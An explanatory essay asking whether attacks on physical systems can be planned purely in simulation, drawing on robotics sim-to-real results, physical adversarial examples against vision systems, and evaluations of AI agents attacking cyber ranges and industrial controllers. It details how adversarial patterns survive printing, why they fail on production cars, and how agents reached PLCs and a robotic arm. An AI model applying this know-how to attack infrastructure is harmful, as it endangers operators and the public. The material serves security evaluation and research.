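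Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much the real data mattered by comparing Swift's method with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealized simulator, a policy trained with domain randomization added, and a controller that steered the drone along a precomputed fastest path. All three completed the course under ideal conditions, where the precomputed path was the quickest of all. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, none of them finished a lap. They did better when given the same data on sensor errors as Swift, but only Swift's method completed the course reliably.

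This comparison was run in a simulator, so it is evidence about the methods rather than a second set of race results. It is still strong evidence against the claim that simulation alone is enough, because domain randomization without the real data fell short at the limits of the drone's performance. But the final correction needed very little flying, since a second round of flights and retraining changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

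Later drones may need fewer measurements of each machine. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a policy that turns processed camera images directly into motor commands and has flown at up to 21 metres a second. Part of its network estimates the drone's state and physical parameters during the flight. Engineers don't have to measure exactly how the camera is mounted, and the same policy can run on different drones without retraining.

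### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

The 2019 robot hand is now outdated, but Akkaya and colleagues reported its failures in unusual detail. Existing software computed the moves to solve the cube, so the hand only had to carry them out without dropping it. The team ran ten trials of each version on the real hand, using the same sequence of moves each time. The table shows how often the hand completed enough moves for a cube that needs 15 quarter-turns and for one that needs 26, the most any cube can need.

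| Training | How the hand sensed the cube's faces | 15 turns | 26 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen randomization, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomization, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, several months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

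Each rate comes from ten trials, so 20% means two successes, and the exact rates are uncertain. The best policy had about 13,000 years of simulated practice and still failed most of the time on the hardest cube.

The paper's summary describes models "trained only in simulation", which is true of the networks. The image network never trained on a real photograph, although the team used real images to measure its errors. The simulator, however, contained the recordings of the real hand's movements, and the team kept improving it during the months of training. Only the cube's friction and other properties were just roughly calibrated, and the team relied on randomization to cover the remaining uncertainty. This favours the strong form, because it shows that a policy can handle an object nobody has measured carefully.

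On an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions, the team compared the simulated and real scores of seven policies. The score was the number of successful turns in a row, up to 50. The policy with hand-chosen randomization averaged 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic randomization averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The simulated test used nearly the same hand-chosen ranges that the first policy had trained on, which probably raised that policy's simulated score.

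Aljalbout and colleagues describe a standard measure of whether simulated scores predict real ones, the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, yᵢ is its score in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. A coefficient of 1 means that the real scores rise in exact proportion with the simulated ones, and 0 means that the simulated scores are no guide to the real ones. For OpenAI's seven policies, the coefficient is about 0.69. The policy with the highest simulated score, 46.7, also had the highest real score, 32.0, so a planner who picked the winner in simulation would have chosen correctly. But the policy in third place in simulation was second from last on the real hand. Calculating the coefficient requires running the policies on the real hand, so a planner who has no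 live trials can't use it to check the simulator.

Such results can also go out of date quickly. An older policy averaged 18.8 turns in the team's previous project, but 4.0 when they ran it again after modifying the hand.

### Where transfer still fails

Contact remains difficult to simulate. Besides the problems with friction and soft materials, Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators replace detailed shapes with simpler ones and check for collisions only at intervals. These approximations matter a great deal for a hand that has to grip something, though hardly at all for a drone that touches nothing. Deformable objects are harder still, because a simulator built for rigid bodies uses the wrong equations for them. Researchers modeling a soft robot arm driven by air pressure started with a detailed simulation of its material and still trained a neural network to add corrective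 forces.

Robots that rely on cameras also lose performance. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies. Li and colleagues found drops as large as 24–30% when policies moved from simulation to reality, and Pumacay and colleagues found drops of 30–50% when the lighting or camera position changed. The larger drops are not purely a result of training in simulation, since a policy trained on real images can also fail when the camera moves.

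Yang and colleagues mention policies that transferred to the real world without further training because their simulated images were realistic enough. Photorealism isn't always necessary, though. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) describes a drone whose image network trained only on simulated images that were not photorealistic. The team randomized whatever the network was supposed to ignore, and the drone flew in the real world without further training. An earlier version had needed a substantial amount of real data.

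A recent experiment shows how hard it is to fairly measure the performance lost between simulation and the world. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) had Spot, a four-legged robot, look for everyday objects on a university floor. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% for the same method in simulation. In two trials the operator had to stop Spot as it tried to walk through a glass wall it hadn't detected, and in five more it wandered into an off-limits area.

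But the simulated robot searched homes only for large and medium-sized objects, while the real one, Spot, also had to find small things such as a whiteboard marker. For large and medium-sized objects alone, Spot succeeded in 25 of 48 trials (52%), almost the same rate as in simulation. Chua and colleagues had also adjusted the system after early tests on the robot, when motion blur made it miss objects as prominent as wheelie bins. The similar success rates are therefore weak evidence that the method would have worked on a first attempt.

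### When realism gets in the way

A more realistic simulator doesn't always produce better robots. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) tested this for robots that navigate by camera, using three kinds of four-legged robot and two simulators. Adding realistic physics didn't help, because the simulation ran so slowly that the policies got too little training, and because they adapted to inaccurate details of the simulated physics. Simple models of how the robot moves, built from real data, worked better.

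A policy that only chooses a route can be trained without simulating the forces on each foot, provided that something else keeps the robot upright. But Truong and colleagues got their improvement by replacing detailed physics with measurements of real movement, which an attacker without those measurements could not do.

Morgenstein and colleagues go further and argue that work on transfer can impede learning. Once a team has spent months matching one simulator to its robot, switching to another takes so much work that the first simulator's limitations restrict the research. Teams have also moved away from heavy domain randomization because it makes policies overcautious, so accurate measurement has become even more important.

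Their other objection is that policies for large robots learn slowly or not at all in simulation. A simulated humanoid has to use the same control gains as the real one, and a gain sets how hard a motor pushes for a given error in position. If a robot doubles in every dimension, the gain it needs grows about sixteenfold, but the greatest force its motors can exert grows only about eightfold. The random movements that start learning therefore keep hitting the motors' limits.

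They solved this by letting a simulated Apollo learn to walk in an unrealistic simulator, with no joint friction, no delays and no limits on its motors. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the same movements with realistic motors in an accurate simulator, and ran that policy on the real robot. This suggests that a planner could search for exploit ideas in a simplified simulator and refine them in an accurate one. It would still need the accurate simulator, which in Apollo's case required extensive measurements of the real robot.

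### From robots to exploits

Like the thermostat, these robots can correct their own mistakes. When OpenAI's robot hand turned the wrong face of the cube, its best policies usually turned it back and tried again. The hand kept working to some extent when the team put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, although the policy had not been trained for any of this. Domain randomization combined with feedback can evidently cover some errors that nobody has listed. A fixed plan lacks this protection. Even Swift's precomputed rival, which had a controller to correct its course, failed when conditions were no longer ideal.

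An attack that used live readings from its target would probably be least reliable at first. In 10,000 simulated trials, OpenAI's policy was slowest and most likely to fail on its first few moves, before it had adapted to its particular hand and cube.

Roboticists can also change the robot to suit the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend motors that respond quickly and consistently, sensors with well-understood errors, and slow movements, which make small inaccuracies matter less. OpenAI's team put more rubber on the fingertips and tuned the motors' force limits by hand. An attacker has to take the target as it is, including any protective devices its owners may have added because they expect trouble. The robots in these experiments also faced very little deliberate opposition. Swift had human opponents but did not react to them, and collisions with them caused four of its ten defeats.

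In other respects, robotics sets a higher standard than an attacker needs to meet. A robot hand that solves the hardest cube in two trials out of ten is useless as a product, but an attacker who needs only one success might accept those odds. Causing harm can also be much easier than performing a skilled task, just as dropping a cube is easier than solving it. A poor transfer rate in robotics therefore doesn't prove that an exploit would fail, though a 20% chance of success falls well short of the strong form, which requires the exploit to work the first time.

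The robot results suggest that simulation alone is most likely to work when the attacker's plan can correct itself and the target is a common type of equipment that somebody has already measured well. If those measurements aren't available, the attacker could buy the same equipment and measure it, as a robotics team would. That might work, but the attacker would no longer be relying on simulation alone.

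## Images and objects designed in software to fool machine vision

Research on machine vision comes close to directly testing the strong form. Researchers compute a misleading pattern in software, print it and show it to a real camera. They have an advantage over roboticists because the system they want to fool is a program. If they have an exact copy of it, they need to model only the printing, the light and the camera.

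### Why early patterns failed on paper

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that makes a machine-learning model give the wrong answer, although people still recognize what it shows. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) represents it as x + δ, where x is the original picture and δ is the change. A neural network's answer depends on thousands of pixels at once, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

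On a screen, the added pattern, δ, can be too small to notice. The tests in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) allowed changes of 2 to 16 steps on a brightness scale of 255. A printer and a camera can easily alter colours by that much. Moving the camera also shifts the pattern onto different pixels from the ones its designers used.

In those tests, printing destroyed the patterns the researchers had designed purely digitally, and the classifier again recognized the photographed images correctly. The researchers then used photographs of printouts to guide the design. The new patterns worked on paper, often reducing the classifier's accuracy to zero, but they worked poorly as digital files. A search that judged patterns only by their digital scores would have rejected them.

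Some early patterns still fooled machine vision after they were printed. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes photographing printed images with a phone, without careful control of light or distance. The printed images still worked when the camera faced the page almost squarely. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued from experiments with road signs that changes of viewpoint undo the effect. The experiments used *detectors*, which have to find an object in a scene before naming it, whereas a *classifier* only names what is in a picture. Five months later, members of the same group reversed part of that conclusion in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which reported physical objects that fooled two standard detectors.

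### A turtle and a stop sign

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed patterns to work across many simulated views, an approach similar to domain randomization in robotics. They then 3D-printed a turtle that a standard image classifier was supposed to label as a rifle, and a baseball that it was supposed to label as an espresso. They had chosen both wrong labels at random. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it.

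In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it a speed limit sign. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, checking every tenth frame. They repeated the experiment with a second classifier and a new set of stickers.

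| Object | Test | Classified as the intended wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 100 photographs | 82% |
| Baseball | 100 photographs | 59% |
| Stop sign, first classifier | Stationary camera | 100% |
| Stop sign, first classifier | Moving car | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, second classifier | Stationary camera | 80% |
| Stop sign, second classifier | Moving car | 87.5% |

The turtle is probably the best evidence for the strong form in this field. Its designers modelled lighting, camera noise and printing errors with what they called a "crude approximation", and the classifier recognized the turtle in only 2 of the 100 photographs. In simulation, 200 designs for ten shapes succeeded from an average of 83.4% of viewpoints, so the turtle did about as well as a typical simulated design and the baseball did worse. Two objects are too few to estimate how often such a design would fail. The wide margin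 also has a drawback, since a pattern that has to work from more viewpoints generally needs larger and more visible changes.

The stop sign attack is weaker evidence. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that simulated variations would miss some physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs to design the attack. If they took those photographs for the project, the attack was not designed through simulation alone. They cropped every test image by hand to match the images used in the design. With partly random cropping, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases.

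Both teams used *white-box* attacks, meaning they had the exact classifier they were trying to fool, including all its parameters. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their method would work in a *black-box* attack, where the attacker does not know how the model works inside. They also built their own classifiers and did not test the method on any car's actual software.

### Production cars

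*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using a black-box approach. But when researchers later tried published attacks on commercial systems of the 2020s, the overall success rates were much lower than they had expected from the academic results.

They identified *spatial memorization*, a common feature of commercial systems, as one likely cause. Once a system recognizes a sign at a location, it keeps the sign in memory for a while, even if it no longer detects the sign in the camera's images. The academic tests scored each image separately, so they didn't account for this memory.

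Remembering earlier detections makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign. Suppose a car checks 20 frames as it approaches a stop sign, and stickers fool the classifier in 85% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of fooling it in all 20 would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. In the other 96% of approaches, the system would recognize the sign at least once and could remember it. Memory also makes it easier to create a false sign. A pattern that the system mistakes for a sign in only 10% of frames would have an 88% chance of fooling it at least once in 20 independent frames. Neighbouring frames are similar and a real system may need several detections, so both effects are probably smaller in practice.

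This part of the gap comes from the memory, which is software, rather than from ink, light or lenses. An exact copy of the car's whole recognition system would have included the memory, but the academic researchers had modelled the wrong system.

A follow-up with some of the same researchers shows how much the goal of the attack matters. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested images that recognition systems mistake for road signs but people don't. They designed the images against other models, without access to the internals of the cars' systems. On two production cars from leading brands, false signs appeared on the display in 97% of runs. The team moved each car away between runs to clear its memory.

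This is strong evidence that a stand-in can be good enough, but the conditions were favourable. The team made ten passes in each scenario on a sunny afternoon and counted a run as a success if the display showed the sign, whether or not the car reacted. They also tested their images outdoors on publicly available models, so the drives may not have been the method's first physical trials.

### Ignorance of the target

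The researchers who tested production cars had to get a pattern through a real camera and did not know the model behind it. Tests run entirely in software isolate the effect of not knowing the model. Ma and colleagues ran an older method against eight sign detectors in software. It succeeded in 98.6% of cases against the detector its designers had used, but in only about 5% on average against the other seven, a drop that physical conditions could not have caused.

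Patterns designed to fool one driving model can also fail on others. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patterns designed against each of four driving planners on the other three. They had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture and a partial effect on closely related ones. *UniAda* (2026) compares three techniques, all of which produced patterns that transferred weakly between two driving models. The paper attributes this to the patterns being specific to one model's internal structure.

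Patterns designed against one model can also fool another if the two are similar enough. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested the case of an attacker whose copy of a car's software differs from the version in the car. Patterns designed against one variant of a driving model succeeded in every test against two other variants whose architecture was somewhat different.

The newer method of Ma and colleagues did well even against unrelated detectors. In software, it succeeded in about 83% of cases on average against the seven detectors that its designers had not used, almost the same as its rate against the one they had used. But the rates for individual detectors ranged from 42% to 100%, so an attacker who knew only the average could not predict the rate against a particular car.

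Patterns may also be more likely to fail once printed if the attacker doesn't know how the target model works. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, studied eight models that judge whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, a use that US election officials have not yet fully adopted. The team altered images of bubbles, printed and scanned tens of thousands of them, and compared the models' mistakes on the digital and scanned versions.

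The team tried five methods that repeatedly submit images to a model. Across eight models, 36 of the 40 combinations of method and model did worse on paper than on screen. Against one model, a black-box method's success rate fell from 50% on screen to about 10% on paper, a drop of 39.6 percentage points. An earlier white-box attack had lost 4 points against the same model. Against another model, the same black-box method fell from 99.6% to zero.

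Printing and scanning distort both kinds of pattern, so the attacker's knowledge probably explains part of the difference. Some of the black-box methods search for the nearest point at which the model's output changes, which leaves little margin for printing errors. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

One method worked better when printed than on screen against six of the eight models. For the physical test, the team had trained this method's stand-in model on printed and scanned bubbles. Training on real scans may have helped, but two other methods used stand-ins trained the same way and showed no consistent improvement.

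The black-box attackers in the ballot study also had more information than the name suggests, because they could submit images to the target model and see its answers. If the model runs in a real voting machine, each submission is a live trial. An attacker using only simulation would need a copy of the model or a good substitute.

An attacker can fill gaps in their knowledge of a target's software without any experiment, unlike gaps in a simulation's physics. An attacker who obtains the exact software no longer needs a stand-in for it, and Eykholt and colleagues argued that reverse engineering a vehicle could yield a close approximation of its software. This supports the strong form of the claim when the target's weakness lies mostly in software that many identical products share.

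### From a wrong answer to a harmful action

Fooling a recognition model does not necessarily make a vehicle behave harmfully. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites 2023 work by Wang and colleagues on complete driving systems, which also track objects, plan a path and control the car. In that work, attacks that made the detector miss more than 70% of objects could still have no effect on the driving.

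A false image's effect on a car can depend on how early the car recognizes it. When Ma and colleagues put false stop signs in front of a simulated car, their own images made it stop in all ten runs, while images from older methods never did. The car recognized the older images only at short range, too late to affect its decisions.

Errors can also grow as they pass through the system. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports tests of a full-size autonomous vehicle with disturbed sensor data. Some disturbances that had little effect on recorded data still caused failures when the vehicle was driving, because each action changes what the sensors receive next. Testing the vision model alone can therefore overstate or understate an attack's strength.

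An attacker with only one attempt would also need to know which design to use. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares two designs for fooling systems that detect vehicles from above. One was stronger in digital tests, but the other was generally more effective after the researchers made and deployed both. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success rates after printing and in real scenes.

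Better design methods may make the second outcome more common, but according to *AdvScene* (2026) they do not by themselves solve the problem of evaluation, because a printed pattern has to keep working despite changes in distance, angle and light that a limited set of photographs may not cover. *AdvScene* instead tests a fixed pattern in a digital reconstruction of a real scene, where the view can be varied systematically. An attacker could do the same without a live trial, but would need enough images of the place to reconstruct it and a good enough copy of the target's software to judge the result.

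## Cyber ranges and AI agents on industrial controllers

Planning by simulation alone should be most likely to work against software, because in most cyberattacks the attacker sends data straight to a program over a network. To fool a car's camera, an attacker needs a pattern that still works after it has been printed, lit by daylight and seen through a lens.

### Why software is the best case

Suppose the thermostat's program has a safety rule that should switch the heating off after five hours of continuous running. The program counts the minutes in a piece of memory that holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, and after 255 the count goes back to zero. Five hours is 300 minutes, so the count never reaches the limit that would trigger the rule.

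The program's logic is the same in emulation as on a real thermostat, so anyone with an emulated copy can find this mistake without owning a thermostat or a radiator. Every thermostat running this version of the program has it.

That makes all four premises of the strong form easier to satisfy. The attacker needs the program, which may be on sale or free to download, but no measurements of a building. The search can restart the copy after every failed attempt without anyone noticing. A flaw in the copy also exists in the original, and the attacker can confirm it by triggering it again. The optimizer's curse hardly applies, because the copy gives exact results, while a model of the room gives only estimates.

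AI systems already find flaws in real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes challenges based on real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings may be only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI system.

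SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws by itself while being evaluated on other, recently disclosed ones. Because Irregular's challenges included real hardware, these results don't show how well Astra would do with emulated copies alone. But much of the work of finding a software flaw is reading the program and running it, and an emulator allows both.

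### What an emulated program leaves out

If the caretaker's installer set the thermostat's limit to four hours instead of five, the count only has to reach 240, which fits in the memory, and the safety rule works. The program is identical either way, so an attacker who has the program but not the settings can't tell whether the mistake matters in the caretaker's building.

An industrial network's *configuration* includes its passwords, user accounts, software versions and connections between machines, as well as any undocumented changes. Stolen files may contain much of this. An attacker could fill the gaps by probing the live network, but that would no longer be simulation alone.

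A copy of the program contains no people either. A caretaker who finds the room stuffy will turn the heating off by hand. In a company, security staff may disconnect a machine or change a password once they notice an intruder. Their response is hard to plan for because they choose it after seeing the attack.

Even if the limit is five hours and everybody has gone home, the radiators may be too weak to do any harm. With the figures from the earlier example, the room can't get hotter than 25 °C however long the heating runs. The flaw in the program is real, but the attacker still needs a model of the room to find out the flaw's physical effect.

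### AISI's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has built a series of cyber ranges to measure how well AI agents can attack networks. An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI published in early 2026, covers its first two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million *tokens* (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, the newest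 models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

| Published | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 of 32 steps on average |
| Early 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newest models | 1.2–1.4 of 7 steps on average |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | Not solved |
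| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not solved |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs |

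AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing parts of the Cooling Tower range. Its low score was therefore poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. When an attack is a chain of steps, the score shows where the agent stopped, and the agent might have managed the later steps if someone had started it there.

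AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model solved the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could also handle the industrial steps. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

The first complete solution came only a few months after the averages of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in task length per year, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted. A model's failure on a range is therefore weak evidence about the models that will exist six months later.

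The first two ranges were easy targets because the networks were small, the agents started with access to them, and nobody was defending them. AISI also did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off security alarms. For these reasons, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no industrial equipment, so it tests only attacks on IT systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route, unlike The Last Ones. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The agents were told only to take control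 of the research part of the network.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is a very strong result for this one network. Even with a true success rate of 78%, twelve straight successes would happen only about 5% of the time. But AISI used the same network for all twelve runs, so the result doesn't show how much the success rate would vary from one company to the next.

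*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the limits AISI acknowledged. Protective software ran on the computers, but no person or AI system was there to respond to attacks. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse. The network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies accumulate, and its security updates dated from before September 2026. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, so the emulation was less secure than the real system would have been.

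A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the agents an advantage AISI hadn't intended, by letting them reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. This weakens the result as a test of the intended design, although real networks contain mistakes too. It also shows why configuration matters so much to an attacker planning offline, because a faithful copy built from stolen design documents would not have included the mistake.

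In this range, AISI observed the agents forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. If the range represents the target itself, these experiments were live trials. If it represents an attacker's software copy of a real network, they count as simulation alone, and AISI's result is good evidence that such a search can find a working plan. It is not evidence that an attacker could obtain an accurate copy, and AISI did not try a plan from one network on another.

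### Industrial attacks on paper and in simulation

An attacker who controls a company's computers still has to make its physical equipment malfunction. Several organizations have tested whether AI systems can do this second step, in tests ranging from written exercises to a room full of machinery.

Whether the agents' results support the strong form of the claim depends partly on what they could observe while they worked. An agent that starts without a plan and finds one by trying things on the equipment has learned from live trials.

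The least realistic test used no equipment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity vendor Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach particular objectives. In 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best foreign model succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American model 5.2%.

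These models planned without any feedback from a physical process, as an attacker at a desk would have to. But they only had to write plans, so a success means that a plan met Frenos's criteria. Nobody tested whether it would have the intended physical effect. Frenos also supplied the information about the targets, which a real attacker would have to find. It did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

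A second test used a simulated water treatment plant. In the summer of 2025, researchers at PNNL built an agent around Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models. The agent was meant to reconstruct a cyberattack from a written description so that defenders could rehearse against it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that the agent reconstructed the attack, which had more than 100 steps, in three hours, and that people would typically need weeks. PNNL developed the agent and Anthropic sells the model, so neither was a neutral judge of the results.

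The agent, Claude, received feedback from the simulated network. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a run in which a tool the researchers had prepared failed, and Claude noticed the error and switched to another known method. Learning from errors in a simulated plant still counts as simulation alone. However, Claude started from an account of an existing attack and did not have to discover a new one. The test is better evidence that AI saves skilled labour than that AI can find physical-world exploits by itself. The researchers also did not measure how the simulated plant compares with a real one.

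### Real controllers with a simulated process

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether an agent could operate a controller and whether it could harm the process behind it. The team, from two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol, connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes in a hardware-in-the-loop test.

Agents based on five language models started with network access to a controller. They were given a description of the process and a harmful goal, but not the controller's program or a list of which stored values affected which parts of the process. The team ran 240 attempts, which averaged about half an hour each. An attempt succeeded only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful state for a set period. The team judged this from its own record of the process rather than the agents' claims.

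| How far the agent got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Could not read valid data from the controller | 98 |
| Read data, but changed nothing that the process used | 5 |
| Changed something that the process used, but did not sustain the harm | 62 |
| Sustained the harm | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31.3%, and every combination of controller and process had at least one success. Most failures occurred at the first step, where an agent has to work out how to communicate with an unfamiliar device. That is a software problem, and an attacker could practise it on an emulated controller if a faithful one existed.

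In 137 of the 142 attempts that got past this point, the agent changed a value that the process depended on. But in 62 of those 137 (45%), it still did not achieve the intended harm. A controller repeats its calculations continuously and may overwrite a changed value, or the change may be too weak to hold the process in the harmful state. In these cases, the agent needed to know how the process would respond as well as how to operate the controller.

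The agents could find that out by watching the process. Their instructions were to change one thing or a small group of things at a time, check that the controller had stored the new value, and then look at the process. Among the attempts that reached a relevant value, 64.0% succeeded when the agents had a fuller view of the process, compared with 44.2% with a more limited view. The comparison leaves out attempts that failed earlier, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Even so, it suggests that feedback from the process is valuable at the stage where emulating the controller no longer helps.

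An attacker who planned offline would have no view of the real process, so the success rate might be well below 44.2% unless the attacker had a good simulator to practise on. PLCBench can't show how good that simulator would have to be, because its own processes were simplified models. A real tank or turbine might have responded differently to the attacks that succeeded.

All these attempts began after the attacker had reached the controller, so the 31.3% success rate doesn't account for the difficulty of getting that far. Zero Energy tested that earlier step, but on a different kind of network. Multiplying the two success rates would not give a valid estimate of the chance of a complete attack, because the models and defences were different.

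### Physical equipment in a laboratory

*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on physical equipment. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, built a laboratory version of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. It told the AI models only which parts of the network belonged to the test, and gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance about industrial equipment. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives, and in the last one they took control of the arm and moved it.

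This was the most realistic test but also the furthest from simulation alone, because the models learned about the equipment by using it. One model made a change, saw no effect on the operators' displays, and looked for another way. One controller rejected a command at first. In another run, a setting on the equipment prevented a motor from starting remotely, and a planner working only from copies of the software could not have known about it.

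The models relied mostly on the equipment's ordinary functions and on unchanged default passwords, and made little use of new flaws. Such weaknesses depend on how the owner set up the equipment, so even a perfect copy of every program would not reveal them. An attacker could still guess that they exist, because they are common. Against a careless target, knowing what people commonly forget to do may be more useful than an accurate simulator.

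The perfect score warrants some caution because Booz Allen chose the objectives, owned the laboratory and sells protection against the threat it was measuring. The models also had to pause for human approval before any physical action. Moving a robotic arm shows control of one machine, but a physical-world exploit may require several parts of a process to behave in a particular way at once.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on another test, which showed that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop attacks on PLCs used by water utilities. An attacker who practises on an emulated controller can restart it in seconds after a failed attempt, but a real one may need repair or replacement.

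None of these tests required an agent to write its whole plan offline and then carry it out once on equipment it had never touched, so even eight successes out of eight do not confirm the strong form. The tests much more strongly support the modest claim that AI reduces the time and expertise an attack requires. According to Pogorelec, a single run in Booz Allen's laboratory combined work that used to take several specialists days.

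### From a range to a live network

An agent that solves a cyber range has the skills to attack that network under those conditions. Predicting what it would do to a live network requires estimating the effect of every difference between the two, including those that make the range harder than reality and those that make it easier.

The lack of responding defenders probably matters most. Suppose a company's security staff have a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting the attack down. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would have about a 45% chance of finishing unnoticed. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, the chance would be about 11%. In the range, where nobody was watching, both models had perfect scores on the runs they finished. In one of Booz Allen's runs, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just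 over 16 minutes. At the same detection rate, an attack that fast would almost always go unnoticed.

The 5% figure is invented, and an agent that tried to stay hidden could lower it. Sabin quotes a security specialist as saying that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alarms. If a range has no penalty for noise, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent can work quietly or how much that would slow it down.

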